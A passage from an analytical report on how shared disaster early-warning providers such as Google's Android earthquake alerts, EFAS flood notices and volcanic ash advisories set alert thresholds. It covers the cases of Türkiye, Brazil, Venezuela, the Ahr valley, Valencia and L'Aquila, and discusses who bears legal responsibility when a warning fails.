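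In this earthquake, unlike in 2023, a lower threshold would have made a great difference. A loud alert starting at MMI 3 could have reached about 36 million people in time. But only about eight million people experienced moderate shaking (MMI 5), so at most 22% of those alerts would have preceded it. Loud alerts can also do harm. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured that day, mostly through panic rather than building failure, although nobody knows whether any alert contributed.

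The right choice may depend on the time of day. The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., when people can still notice a quiet notification. Mousavi and colleagues concede that at night BeAware would not have woken most sleepers. The newer BeReady alert may partly solve this, but the published rule is still the same at noon and at 4 a.m.

Users also reported less warning than the calculation suggests. In a survey attached to the alert, 50.5% of 67,056 people said it came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% after it. The survey does not disprove the 90% figure, because respondents volunteered and people judge timing poorly in an emergency, but it shows that an alert calculated to be timely may not feel timely to users.

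### False alerts and the case of Brazil

*Android Phones Rival Seismometers in Global Earthquake Warning Network*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that three of 1,279 alerted events up to March 2024 were false alerts, meaning there was no earthquake. It is much more common for people to receive an alert for a real earthquake but feel nothing. In the *Science* paper *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report that 85% of recipients who gave feedback had felt shaking.

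Early on 14 February 2025, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that the national seismic network, which can record tremors below magnitude 2, had detected nothing. Its coordinator, Sergio Fontes, suggested that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. Google apologised, said it had picked up unusual phone signals near the coast, and switched the system off in Brazil, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*.

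The estimate was wrong here too, but this time a different threshold could have helped. If phones in every country accidentally produced an earthquake-like pattern once every five years, about one alerted event in 240 would be false in Türkiye, where Google sent alerts for 203 events between June 2021 and September 2025. In a country with one real alert every ten years, two out of three would be false. Brazil has few earthquakes, so it could reasonably ask for a higher confidence level before an alert goes out. The most extreme form of this is switching the system off.

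### Venezuela, where there was no other warning

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart. By 3 July they had killed at least 2,295 people and injured more than 11,000, according to *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026), a report from EMSC, a European earthquake information centre. Venezuela had no national early warning system. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that Google alerted 11.4 million people, some of them up to two minutes before the shaking. The first alerts went out six seconds after phones began to detect the earthquake, and nearly 1.4 million were TakeAction alerts.

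The new algorithm did much better than the old one on an earthquake its developers had not seen before, with 1.4 million loud alerts instead of 469. Its estimates were still imperfect, and it treated the two earthquakes as one large event. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes a screenshot of an alert that gave the magnitude as 6.2, though this may have been an early estimate. The hit rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't include how many people experienced MMI 5 or more or how many of them got TakeAction in time.

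It is also unclear how many lives the alerts saved. Simon (2026), in the Harvard article *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, suggests perhaps several hundred but does not explain the figure. The Next Web considered it too soon to know. Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system at Google and teaches at Harvard, points to videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. They show some warnings arrived in time and people acted on them. But the videos leave out people whose phones stayed silent and those who died.

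MMI 5 became Venezuela's threshold for a loud alarm because no other system was running, though nobody in the country had chosen it.

### Do users mind unnecessary alerts?

Google's surveys suggest that users accept many unnecessary alerts. Stogaitis reports that more than 1.5 million people have answered the survey and that 85% found the alerts "very helpful", including 79% of those who received an alert but felt no earthquake. If that holds for everyone, Google could lower its thresholds without annoying many people.

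The 79% is weak evidence for this, however. The survey comes with the alert, so it covers only people who received one and chose to answer. Google had sent 790 million alerts by then, so there was about one response for every 500. People who had turned the alerts off in annoyance could not take part. Most of the people who felt nothing had also received an alert for a real earthquake nearby, which is very different from an alert for an earthquake that never happened. One favourable answer also does not show how someone would feel after the tenth such alert, which is the subject of studies of the cry-wolf effect.

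The April 2025 survey had a contrary result on one measure. People who felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less. Late alerts reduced trust more, and most of the people who lost trust had received their alerts after the shaking.

Missing alerts also drew complaints. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used Google's Gemini model to analyse 511 posts on X about the April 2025 alerts. Only 35 criticised the system. Of those, 31 came from people who had expected an alert and got none, and four said the warning was too short. The search used the Turkish words for "Android earthquake", so it probably missed people who were annoyed by an alert but did not know its source.

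### Will governments leave it to Google?

Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked the BBC whether some places might decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". A government that expects phones to warn its people has less reason to pay for seismometers and risks less politically by doing nothing. But phones detect earthquakes badly where few people live, and Google's alerts do not reach iPhones, which are about 30% of the world's smartphones.

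Google replies that the system supplements national ones and does not replace them. That is a reasonable description in Japan, which has its own, but Venezuela had no national system to supplement. Scientists regard the country's seismic infrastructure as practically nonexistent, according to Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026).

There is no clear evidence so far that any government has dropped a planned system because of Google, and most never planned one. Stogaitis estimates that only about 250 million people had access to early warnings in 2019, before the Android alerts began, compared with 2.5 billion in 2025. Finazzi and colleagues attribute the shortage of public systems to cost and legal obstacles, which both predate Google's alerts. Simon counts only seven countries with government-run systems. The argument that Google's alerts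 lead governments to neglect their own systems would be stronger if governments that had budgeted for a network cancelled it after Google arrived.

A public system can use Google without handing over every decision, as ShakeAlert does. The US Geological Survey runs ShakeAlert with 1,675 sensors in California, Oregon and Washington, and Google delivers its alerts to Android phones there. The agency publishes a minimum level for each way of sending an alert. Government emergency messages, which make phones sound loudly, start at magnitude 5 and MMI 4, and apps can start at magnitude 4.5 and MMI 3.

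A Californian forecast to feel MMI 4 shaking from a magnitude 6 earthquake gets a loud message. In April 2025, someone in Türkiye with the same forecast got a quiet notification. The ShakeAlert threshold may be too low for some people, but Californians can find out which public agency set it and ask for a change.

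## Who answers for a shared warning that fails?

Responsibility for a shared warning is often hard to assign, because one body makes the forecast, another issues the warning and a third evacuates people. After most of the disasters below, prosecutors and judges pursued the people at the end of this chain.

### The Ahr valley in July 2021

The Ahr is a small tributary of the Rhine in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. On 14 July 2021, heavy rain on wet ground raised the river at the town of Altenahr by about nine metres in 12 hours. It peaked there at 10.2 metres around midnight, compared with 3.7 metres in a flood in June 2016. The flood killed 135 people in the valley.

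Within days Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist who had helped set up EFAS, argued that the authorities had known enough to get people to safety. In her IPS article, *Europe's Catastrophic Flooding Was Forecast Well in Advance*, she counted around 25 warnings for parts of the Rhine and the Meuse. The European Commission's manager for EFAS told the state that EFAS did not support her statements. A member of the state parliament then asked which warnings had arrived, and in January 2022 the state's environment ministry published the emails. The state environment agency, which runs the flood forecasting centre, had received ten emails.

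| Sent in July 2021 | River or region | Country | Type | Chance of a 5-year flood | Chance of a 20-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th, 07:18 | Aare | Switzerland | Formal | 45% | 6% |
| 10th, 11:35 | Rhine | Germany | Informal | 50% | 22% |
| 11th, 11:12 | Rhine | Germany | Formal | 49% | 25% |
| 12th, 11:31 | Rhine | Switzerland | Formal | 84% | 37% |
| 13th, 07:48 | Rhine | Netherlands | Formal | 78% | 45% |
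| 13th, 11:24 | Nahe | Germany | Informal | 75% | 57% |
| 13th, 11:25 | Trier and Koblenz | Germany | Flash flood | Not given | Not given |
| 14th, 07:43 | Moselle | Germany | Formal | 100% | 85% |
| 14th, 07:46 | Rheinhessen-Pfalz | Germany | Flash flood | Not given | Not given |
| 14th, 11:31 | Sauer | Luxembourg | Informal | 50% | 35% |

No email mentioned the Ahr. The closest was the flash-flood notice of 13 July for the Koblenz region, which contains the Ahr valley. It arrived some 36 hours ahead and put the earliest peak at midnight on the night of 14 to 15 July, which was about right. It gave the share of the region prone to landslides, but no river, probability or flow.

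EFAS's rules explain much of the gap. The Ahr drains about 750 square kilometres at Altenahr, and EFAS at that time issued formal notices only for catchments of at least 2,000. It used only five of the state's gauges, all on larger rivers. The rain forecasts were better. Magnusson, Simmons and colleagues found in *Extreme rain in Germany and Belgium in July 2021* that ECMWF predicted an extreme event with high confidence three days ahead, though the amount of rain and the share that would run into rivers remained very uncertain.

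Cloke was right that the authorities knew a major flood was coming to the region, but the ministry was also right that EFAS warnings had not shown them which valley it would destroy. According to the ministry, Cloke said at a meeting of EFAS partners that October that she now understood nobody had been able to imagine a flood of that size.

#### The advice to Brussels

The EU's emergency centre, which coordinates help between countries, got its own assessment from a partnership of 19 European institutions about 12 hours before the floods, according to Molini's *2021 Central Europe floods*. No product for estimating flash-flood damage existed yet, so the partnership assessed the large rivers, but most of the deaths happened in a few small valleys.

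The advisers used a grid that combined the likelihood of damage with the resources needed. They rated the likelihood high because the chance of a 5-year flood was above 60%. They rated the need "national" because the affected countries could cope well on their own, so the grid gave "prepare". The same flood in a country that needed outside help would have given "act". The alarm threshold therefore includes a judgement about wealth, which worked against people in a rich country whose local services were about to be overwhelmed.

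At 12:25 on 14 July 2021, Germany's federal civil protection office received the daily bulletin from ECHO, the European Commission's civil protection department. The bulletin listed German flood warnings for Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia but none for Rhineland-Palatinate. It did include a forecast of strong and rapid rises on the Rhine and its tributaries (ECHO, 2021).

#### What the district did

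In Germany the states forecast floods and the districts protect people from them. The flood centre in Mainz had staff on duty around the clock from 8 July. It published regional warning maps at 11:17 and 17:17 on 14 July, and warned through phone apps that the flood danger on the Ahr was "very high", with flash floods possible within 24 hours.

The district of Ahrweiler had planned for a 100-year flood of four to five metres, a figure based on about 80 years of measurements that left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910. An official who took the highest warning seriously would still have prepared for only half the water that came. According to the agency's slides, local emergency plans were also not yet based on probabilities.

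The state's justice ministry, in *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz im Zusammenhang mit der Flutkatastrophe* (2024), set out the district's evening from the prosecutors' findings:

- At 14:34 the volunteer head of disaster protection sent a first app warning about local flooding.
- At 17:40 his operations team took command. Who was on the team was partly a matter of chance, because there was no duty roster.
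- At 19:35 a second app warning told people to avoid ground-floor flats.
- At about 21:00 the team recognised the danger to the towns on the lower Ahr.
- At about 22:04 it declared the highest alert level.
- At 23:09 it recommended that people within 50 metres of the river leave.

The head of the district, Jürgen Pföhler, was with the team for about an hour that evening. Warnings needed approval from him or from others who were absent, which caused delays. More than an hour passed between the highest alert level and the message to the public.

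#### How the cases ended

Koblenz prosecutors investigated Pföhler and the leader of the operations team for negligent homicide by omission. Police interviewed more than 300 witnesses and analysed 11,000 emergency calls. In April 2024 the prosecutors closed the case, although they had found that both men had a legal duty to protect residents, that the district's command system was defective and that Pföhler should have stayed with the team.

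The case failed on causation. Under German law, an omission causes a death only if the required action would have prevented it with a probability bordering on certainty. Prosecutors could not show this for any victim. Some people had refused to leave, others went back for their belongings, and many older people were asleep. The disaster expert the prosecutors had consulted thought that a mass evacuation, once the scale of the disaster was clear, might have killed more people than it saved.

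This standard fits badly with any system that works on probabilities. Suppose an earlier warning would have given each of the 135 victims a 70% chance of surviving. It would have saved about 95 of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. But nobody could show that any particular victim would almost certainly have survived, so nobody would be criminally responsible for any of the deaths.

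Johanna Orth, 22, died in the flood, and her parents kept contesting the decision not to bring charges. Their lawyer's firm, Caspers Mock, cites Ingeborg Puppe, a criminal law professor who specializes in causation and considers the decision legally untenable. The prosecutor general upheld it in October 2025. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz's *FAQ* explains that German law forbids prosecutors from bringing a charge when they think acquittal is more likely than conviction, and that they could commit a crime by doing so.

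The parents then asked the higher regional court in Koblenz to order a prosecution. In May 2026 the court rejected the request as inadmissible because its 4,156 pages, many of them copied from the files, did not give a self-contained account of the facts (Burhoff, *StPO II*, 2026). No ordinary appeal was left, according to Express' *Endgültig keine Anklage wegen Ahrtalflut*. In October the parents filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court (Rhein-Zeitung, *Eltern von Ahrtal-Flutopfer legen Verfassungsbeschwerde ein*, 2026).

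Pföhler may still lose his pension. The state has brought a disciplinary suit against him at the administrative court in Trier, which had set no hearing date by 3 December 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026). A disciplinary court can find that an official broke his duties without establishing that a particular person would have lived had he done his duty.

The political consequences came sooner. The state parliament held a committee of inquiry, which opposition members had requested two months after the flood. The state's interior minister resigned in October 2022. Anne Spiegel, the state's environment minister in 2021, had already resigned from a federal post that April over her conduct after the flood.

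### Valencia in October 2024

On 29 October 2024 flash floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Many died along the Poyo, a usually dry channel that drains less than 500 square kilometres. As on the Ahr, the catchment was too small for a formal EFAS notice. The flash-flood rule could apply, but Casado Rodríguez explains that EFAS sends only one such notice per administrative region, so a notice could not have singled out the Poyo.

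Spain's national forecast was clearer than Germany's had been. The weather agency raised its rain warning to red on the morning of the Valencia floods, and the University of Valencia had cancelled its classes the evening before. The regional government, which was responsible for the emergency response, did not send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11, after many victims had drowned. The regional government and the river authority, a national agency, blamed each other for the delay.

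In March 2025 an investigating judge in the town of Catarroja named two suspects, the region's former interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and her former deputy for emergencies. The judge considered the deaths avoidable and the alert late and wrong in its content. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation that November. The case was still under investigation at the end of 2025, and a judge at that stage needs only indications of guilt. A conviction would have to overcome the problem of causation that ended the German case. But it is easier to argue that an earlier alert would have reached a particular victim when the message goes to every phone than when it goes through an app few people have installed.

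### What a state owes its own people

Victims who cannot get an official convicted may still have a claim against the state. The leading case is *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). In July 2000, mudslides hit Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus where they were a known danger. A research institute had urged the authorities to repair a protective dam and set up observation posts that could warn residents, but they did neither. After the first mudslide, nobody stopped residents from returning home, and a stronger one hit the next day.

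The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life. A state must take practical steps, including a warning system, against a natural hazard that is imminent and clearly identifiable. The court found a second violation because Russia never properly investigated who was responsible.

In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a domestic violence case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures with a real prospect of changing the outcome, even without near certainty that they would have worked. A warning with a 70% chance of changing the outcome could meet that test. The Orths could therefore lose in every German court and still have an arguable case in Strasbourg.

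The judgment leaves the alarm threshold to governments. The court accepted that states must choose where to spend their money, and that they have more freedom in this choice for natural hazards than for dangerous industries. It would probably not rule against a state for picking a 40% threshold over a 20% one. A state that never chose a threshold, or ignored its own experts, is in a weaker position.

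A treaty may soon extend the duty beyond Europe. In 2016 the UN's International Law Commission finished draft articles on protecting people in disasters. They would require every state to reduce the risk of disasters, including through early warning systems, and to cooperate with other states. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to turn the draft into a binding agreement by the end of 2027. The draft has no rules on compensation when a shared provider gets a forecast wrong.

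### Intergovernmental centres

National courts can rarely hear a case against an intergovernmental body. ECMWF's member states have given it immunity for its official activities, with a few exceptions such as traffic accidents, and ECMWF can choose to waive it. The UN's immunity is just as strong. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the victims' lawsuit because of this immunity.

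EFAS is a partial exception because it belongs to the EU, and EU courts can order the EU to pay damages. A claimant must prove a serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused the harm. This would be hard because EFAS sends its warnings only to agencies, which then decide what to do.

Providers also use disclaimers. UNESCO/IOC's Pacific tsunami guide states that UNESCO does not guarantee the "timeliness, currency, correctness, accuracy, reliability" of the information, and that official warnings come from national authorities. The guide calls accurate tsunami forecasting a science "still in its infancy". A fisherman in Tonga never agreed to the disclaimer, so it cannot take away his rights against his own government. But it makes it harder for that government to claim later that it was entitled to rely on the forecast without checking it.

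The case for immunity is that these services are free and their members asked for them. If ECMWF had to pay for every missed flood in dozens of countries, it might charge for its forecasts or withdraw them from rivers where they are least accurate, which are often in the poorest countries. But immunity also takes away one way for victims to make the provider disclose its records.

### A state that warns other states

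The United States has never had to pay damages because another country did not get a tsunami warning. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 220,000 people, relatives of European tourists sued Thailand, the hotel group Accor and the US agency that runs the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in a federal court in New York. The centre had detected the earthquake within minutes but had no warning system for alerting countries around the Indian Ocean. The litigation did not establish that the agency was liable.

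Such claims have little chance under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake was made in the United States. The act therefore does not cover deaths in Chile caused by a careless message from Hawaii.

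Americans who sue over a failed warning do not do much better. In 1980, lobster fishermen drowned in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast after leaving a broken weather buoy unrepaired. A trial court awarded their families damages, but an appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986), reasoning that how to spend a forecasting budget is a policy choice that judges should not review. Setting a probability threshold is a similar choice, so a US court would probably decline to review it too.

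### Scientists and officials in the dock

In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientific experts and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, to six years in prison for manslaughter. They had met in L'Aquila six days before the 2009 earthquake to assess a swarm of small tremors. The charge was that they had given the public inadequate and falsely reassuring information about the risk, though many scientists abroad understood the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake.

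An appeals court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. De Bernardinis had wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. Relatives testified that victims who usually slept outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside because of the reassurance.

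Causation was easier to prove here than on the Ahr because a court could compare what people did before and after a statement. A forecaster who wrongly says "you are safe" therefore runs a greater legal risk than one who says nothing. The final outcome also supports separating hazard assessment from public advice, since the court acquitted the people who assessed the hazard and convicted the official who told the public what to make of it.

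### Companies

A company has no immunity, but it can limit its liability by contract. Google's general terms of service for American users cap its liability at 200 dollars or the fees the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. The cap would apply to damage such as a flooded car, but the terms exempt death and personal injury from it. If a driver drowned, the family would still have to prove that Google had a duty to warn and breached it.

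#### The EU's product liability directive

That proof is about to get easier in the EU. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it was not negligent. Software, including AI, counts as a product, even if a company gives it away as part of its business. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

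Several of the directive's rules suit warning systems. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so, and the directive's preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume either one, provided the victim shows it is likely.

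Earthquake alerts on a phone seem to fall under the directive because they are a function of the phone's software. It is less clear whether the directive covers a flood forecast on a website. The preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, and a predicted river flow looks like information. The same prediction might be covered if it automatically set off a siren, since the directive includes digital services that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system.

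Only individuals can claim, so a government that relied on a company's forecast would have to use its contract or ordinary negligence law. Open-source software released outside commercial activity is also exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for it.

Not every missed alert will be a defect. A company can also defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Google could not easily have used this defence for its underestimate of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, because its revised algorithm later got a far better result from the same phone data. The directive doesn't apply in Türkiye, which is outside the EU, but it will apply in Greece, where the same alerts run.

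#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that ranks emergency calls or decides where to send ambulances and fire engines first, as well as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The list does not include forecasting floods or warning the public of earthquakes.

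The Act treats AI that sorts emergency calls after a flood as high-risk, but usually not AI that helps decide whether to warn people beforehand. A hazard model could still be covered in some uses, such as when a water company lets an AI forecast open a dam's gates, because the forecast may then be a safety component. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list. The delay would not affect most warning systems, because the duties don't apply to them.

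### Why officials are blamed for misses

Missed disasters led to criminal investigations in Ahrweiler, Valencia and L'Aquila, but false alarms seldom lead to any. A missed disaster has identifiable victims with families, while the harm from a false alarm is spread over thousands of people who each lose a day.

People have sometimes been punished or criticised for raising an alarm. After a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, one employee was fired and the head of the emergency agency resigned, though the alert was a mistake in a drill, not a failed forecast. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur, was reported to the police for predictions that alarmed people near L'Aquila in 2009. In 1998 the former Thai weather chief Smith Dharmasaroja warned that a tsunami could hit the country's south-west coast, and officials and businesses accused him of scaring off tourists. After the 2004 tsunami, the government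 put him in charge of a new warning centre.

Under the cost-loss rule, an official who is blamed for missed floods but not for false alarms may set the threshold too low. In country B, an alert costs 4 and a missed flood costs 10, so the right threshold is 40%. If the official fears prosecution and therefore treats a missed flood as a loss of 25, the threshold falls to 4/25, or 16%. The official then alerts on every day with a 20% forecast, which raises the country's total cost over the 1,000 days in the earlier example from 460 to 580.

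Punishing false alarms too would push the threshold back up. If M is the personal penalty for a miss and F the penalty for a false alarm, the official alerts when the probability exceeds

(C + F) / (L + M + F)

This threshold equals the country's own C/L when F/M = C/(L − C). In country B, the penalty for a false alarm would have to be two-thirds of the penalty for a miss. In country A, where an alert costs only 1, it would have to be one-ninth. Penalizing misses somewhat more than false alarms is therefore right wherever protection is cheap, but it does harm where obeying an alert is expensive, as in a city evacuation.

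Italy had an apparent case of defensive over-warning three months after the L'Aquila verdict. After a magnitude 4.8 earthquake in Garfagnana, Tuscany, in January 2013, seismologists told the civil protection department that another shock was possible. The department passed the message to mayors, who told people to leave their homes. Thousands spent a winter night outdoors or in cars and sports halls, and no large earthquake came. The seismologists, the department and the mayors each had a reason to pass the message on and no reason to stop it. It is hard to say how common defensive over-warning is, because officials issue the same alert whether they are being cautious or are afraid of blame.

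Fear of blame can also make officials avoid information. The Ahr prosecutors excused the late warnings partly because the operations team had no accurate picture of the flood. If the district had paid for better data, its officials might have been more open to blame. The law can counter this by treating the lack of an information system as a breach in itself. The prosecutors did so, but the breach went unpunished because there was no proof of causation.

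A shared provider often faces pressure to issue fewer alerts. No court threatens EFAS over a missed flood, but its partners complain about false alarms, and in 2022 those complaints kept the flash-flood threshold unchanged despite more misses. A national official may therefore want alerts at 16% from a provider whose users have pushed it to a higher threshold.

### When a state only passes the number on

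Suppose a provider emails an alert only when the probability of a flood is at least 50%, and its forecast for a river is 35%. It sends no email, the national authority has no threshold of its own, and a town on the river floods. The provider followed its published rule, and the authority did not ignore an alert, because it never received one.

Under the reasoning in *Budayeva*, the state still answers to its residents, because it has a duty to have a working warning system, and using someone else's does not transfer that duty. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could see and change. If its staff could see the 35% on a website, the authority could have acted on it, as EFAS partners can. If the provider showed only "alert" or "no alert", the authority could not choose differently, and the provider made the value judgement alone.

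The provider's share of responsibility is largest when the number itself is wrong for a reason the provider should have found, such as a software fault or an untested update. This is also the worst case for victims, because the provider may be immune or abroad, while the state, which they can take to court, could not have known about the error. The state could pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the provider, but only if an agreement between them allows it.

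An authority that overrides a correct warning can face prosecution. Minutes after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in February 2010, the tsunami warning centre in Hawaii issued a warning for the country. Chile's navy withdrew its own alert while waves were still arriving, and the tsunami killed more than 150 people. Chilean prosecutors charged naval and emergency officials with negligent homicide, and the case ended in 2016 without a trial after the defendants agreed to make payments.

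Memory of that night may help explain why Chile evacuated most of its coast in July 2025, although some of the waves that arrived were high enough to justify the decision.

### Records, reviews and compensation

Some remedies do not depend on finding someone at fault. One is a log of what the provider forecast, who received it and when. The dispute over EFAS in 2021 became much clearer once the ministry published ten emails with their times and probabilities. The EU bulletin became public through a freedom-of-information request. For an automatic alarm, a useful log would also record the model version and the threshold in force. It would include alerts the system evaluated but did not send, because nobody can reconstruct a missed warning without them.

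A provider that publishes its hits, misses and false alarms for each country every year gives national authorities a reason to adjust their own thresholds before a disaster. The figure that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) publishes leaves out misses.

Reviews after the event have the widest scope. The Ahr prosecutors stressed that they were assessing criminal guilt, not the disaster as a whole. The state environment agency published its own technical report, *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022), and ECMWF reviewed its own rain forecasts. Both had the data and expertise but were judging their own work. Parliament's inquiry was more independent of the forecasters, but it split along party lines from its first day because the opposition had asked for it.

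Warning services could copy the way aviation investigates accidents. Under international rules, accident investigators work separately from any court and aim only to prevent the next crash, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. A similar investigator of the Ahr flood could have followed the warning through every institution involved, from ECMWF's computers to the town of Sinzig, where 12 residents of a home for people with disabilities drowned.

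The technical response has also been faster than the legal one. Two weeks after the flood, Rhineland-Palatinate began sending EFAS data from the Altenahr gauge. In October 2021 its forecasters called for higher warning levels, for historical floods to be included in the statistics, and for everyone to accept early false alarms as useful practice. The EU's advisers have since gained a flash-flood product.

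Compensation can also be separated from blame. Germany set up a reconstruction fund of up to 30 billion euros for the areas hit by the July 2021 floods, and households could apply for help with their losses without proving that anyone had warned them too late. Poorer countries cannot finance a fund of that size, so a family that loses its house there after a missed warning depends much more on finding someone to sue.

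## Which ways of dividing the decision exist, and how do they compare?

Compensation comes after a loss, but whether people are warned beforehand depends on who controls the threshold. Countries that share a provider have divided that decision in five main ways.

| Arrangement | What the decider needs to know | Who bears the errors | How it tends to fail | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider sets one number for all | How the forecast performs in every country | People whose costs differ from those the provider assumed | Nobody in the country can correct a bad fit | Google's earthquake alerts; volcanic ash until 2010 |
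| The provider sends probabilities and each state decides | Its own costs, losses and evacuation times | The state's own population | Nobody decides in time | Atlantic hurricanes |
| Members negotiate a common rule | Every member's costs and error rates | Members whose needs are unusual | Talks are slow and favour the rule already in force | EFAS notifications |
| The provider sets a default that a state may replace | What suits the states least likely to reply | States that keep a default that does not fit | Nobody replaces it | Pacific tsunami tables; European ash policy since 2015 |
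| Forecaster, government and funder agree a trigger in advance | Past forecast performance, the cost of acting and the budget | The funder pays for false alarms and families suffer the misses | A disaster falls outside the trigger | Flood payments in Bangladesh |

Many of these services use physical models and human forecasters rather than AI, but they show how each way of dividing the threshold decision works in practice.

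### Volcanic ash in 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and shut it down. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres forecast where ash clouds will drift. The UK Met Office runs the London centre, which covers Iceland. Until 2010, airlines and air traffic controllers worldwide followed a single rule from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to avoid ash at any concentration.

The cost-loss rule explains why this worked for so long. On most routes a detour uses some extra fuel, while a crash could kill hundreds of people, so even a tiny risk justifies going round. But when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, its ash covered much of Europe and aircraft could not go round it. FlightGlobal puts the airlines' losses over six days of closure at 1.7 billion dollars, and DW's *Ash approaching* (2011) reports that the eruption grounded more than 100,000 flights and stranded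 eight million passengers. The forecasts were right that ash was present, but the problem was that the threshold treated any amount of ash as a hazard.

*A history of ash and aviation*, by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes how the CAA replaced that threshold. The CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly denser ash, but engine manufacturers wanted more data before they would agree. On 19 April, European transport ministers agreed on three bands of ash concentration. The next day the CAA's board set a safety limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and British airspace reopened at 22:00. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the limit.

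The Met Office (2010) then announced that it would forecast ash against the new limit. The regulator had set the limit, and the forecaster worked out where ash would exceed it. The earthquake commission recommended a similar division of roles after L'Aquila.

On 17 May the CAA raised the threshold for its no-fly zone again, to 4 milligrams, and limited the time aircraft could spend in concentrations between 2 and 4. *COV6 Ash Forum Summary* attributes the gradual move away from zero tolerance to monitoring flights and pressure from the airlines. To fly in the 2 to 4 range, airlines had to show regulators confirmation from their manufacturers that the engines could tolerate the ash. According to DW's *Rule change*, only the British carrier Flybe had done so at first. The airlines, which paid for the closures, took part in the talks, but only the regulators represented passengers, who would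 have suffered most from a limit set too high.

### One ash forecast, two limits

When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, European regulators all used ash charts from London, but Britain and Germany made different decisions about their own airspace. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, described the charts as a way to help national authorities make those decisions.

Britain let an airline fly through denser ash if the CAA had accepted its safety case, a document that sets out how the airline will control the risk. No airline had yet presented one for the densest zone, according to Financial Mirror's *Europe in wrangle over new ash crisis rules*. Germany refused to clear flights above 2 milligrams unless the airline provided hard scientific proof that they were safe. If the forecast was 3 milligrams, an airline with an accepted safety case could therefore fly over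 Britain but would still need that proof to fly over Germany. On 25 May Germany closed airports in Hamburg, Bremen and Berlin for several hours.

Neither country had much evidence for its limit. The Local's *Ash airspace closure possibly unnecessary* (2011) reports that Germany's 52 measuring stations could detect ash but not its concentration, so the closure rested mainly on London's simulations. The German pilots' association told The Christian Science Monitor (*German airports reopen after volcanic ash cloud delay*) that officials had taken a very conservative estimate and added a safety margin. The transport minister blamed aircraft manufacturers for not revealing how much ash their engines could take. To show that there was no danger, Ryanair flew a plane through Scottish airspace where high ash concentrations were forecast. But ash clouds are patchy, so the plane may not have met much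 ash.

IATA (2011), the airlines' trade association, warned that national decisions in Europe could again be inconsistent. The disruption was much smaller this time. Airlines cancelled only 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe between 23 and 25 May, according to CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. The eruption was also shorter, so the new rules can explain only part of the reduction.

### From a fixed limit to probabilities

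EASA's *Flight in Airspace with Contamination of Volcanic Ash* (2015) turned the airlines' right to decide into a default. It recommended that states not normally close airspace because of forecast ash, except close to the volcano, and that each airline decide whether to fly using a risk assessment accepted by its regulator. States can still choose otherwise. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, collects the states' policies and summarises them in maps, so an airline can check which states differ before it plans a route.

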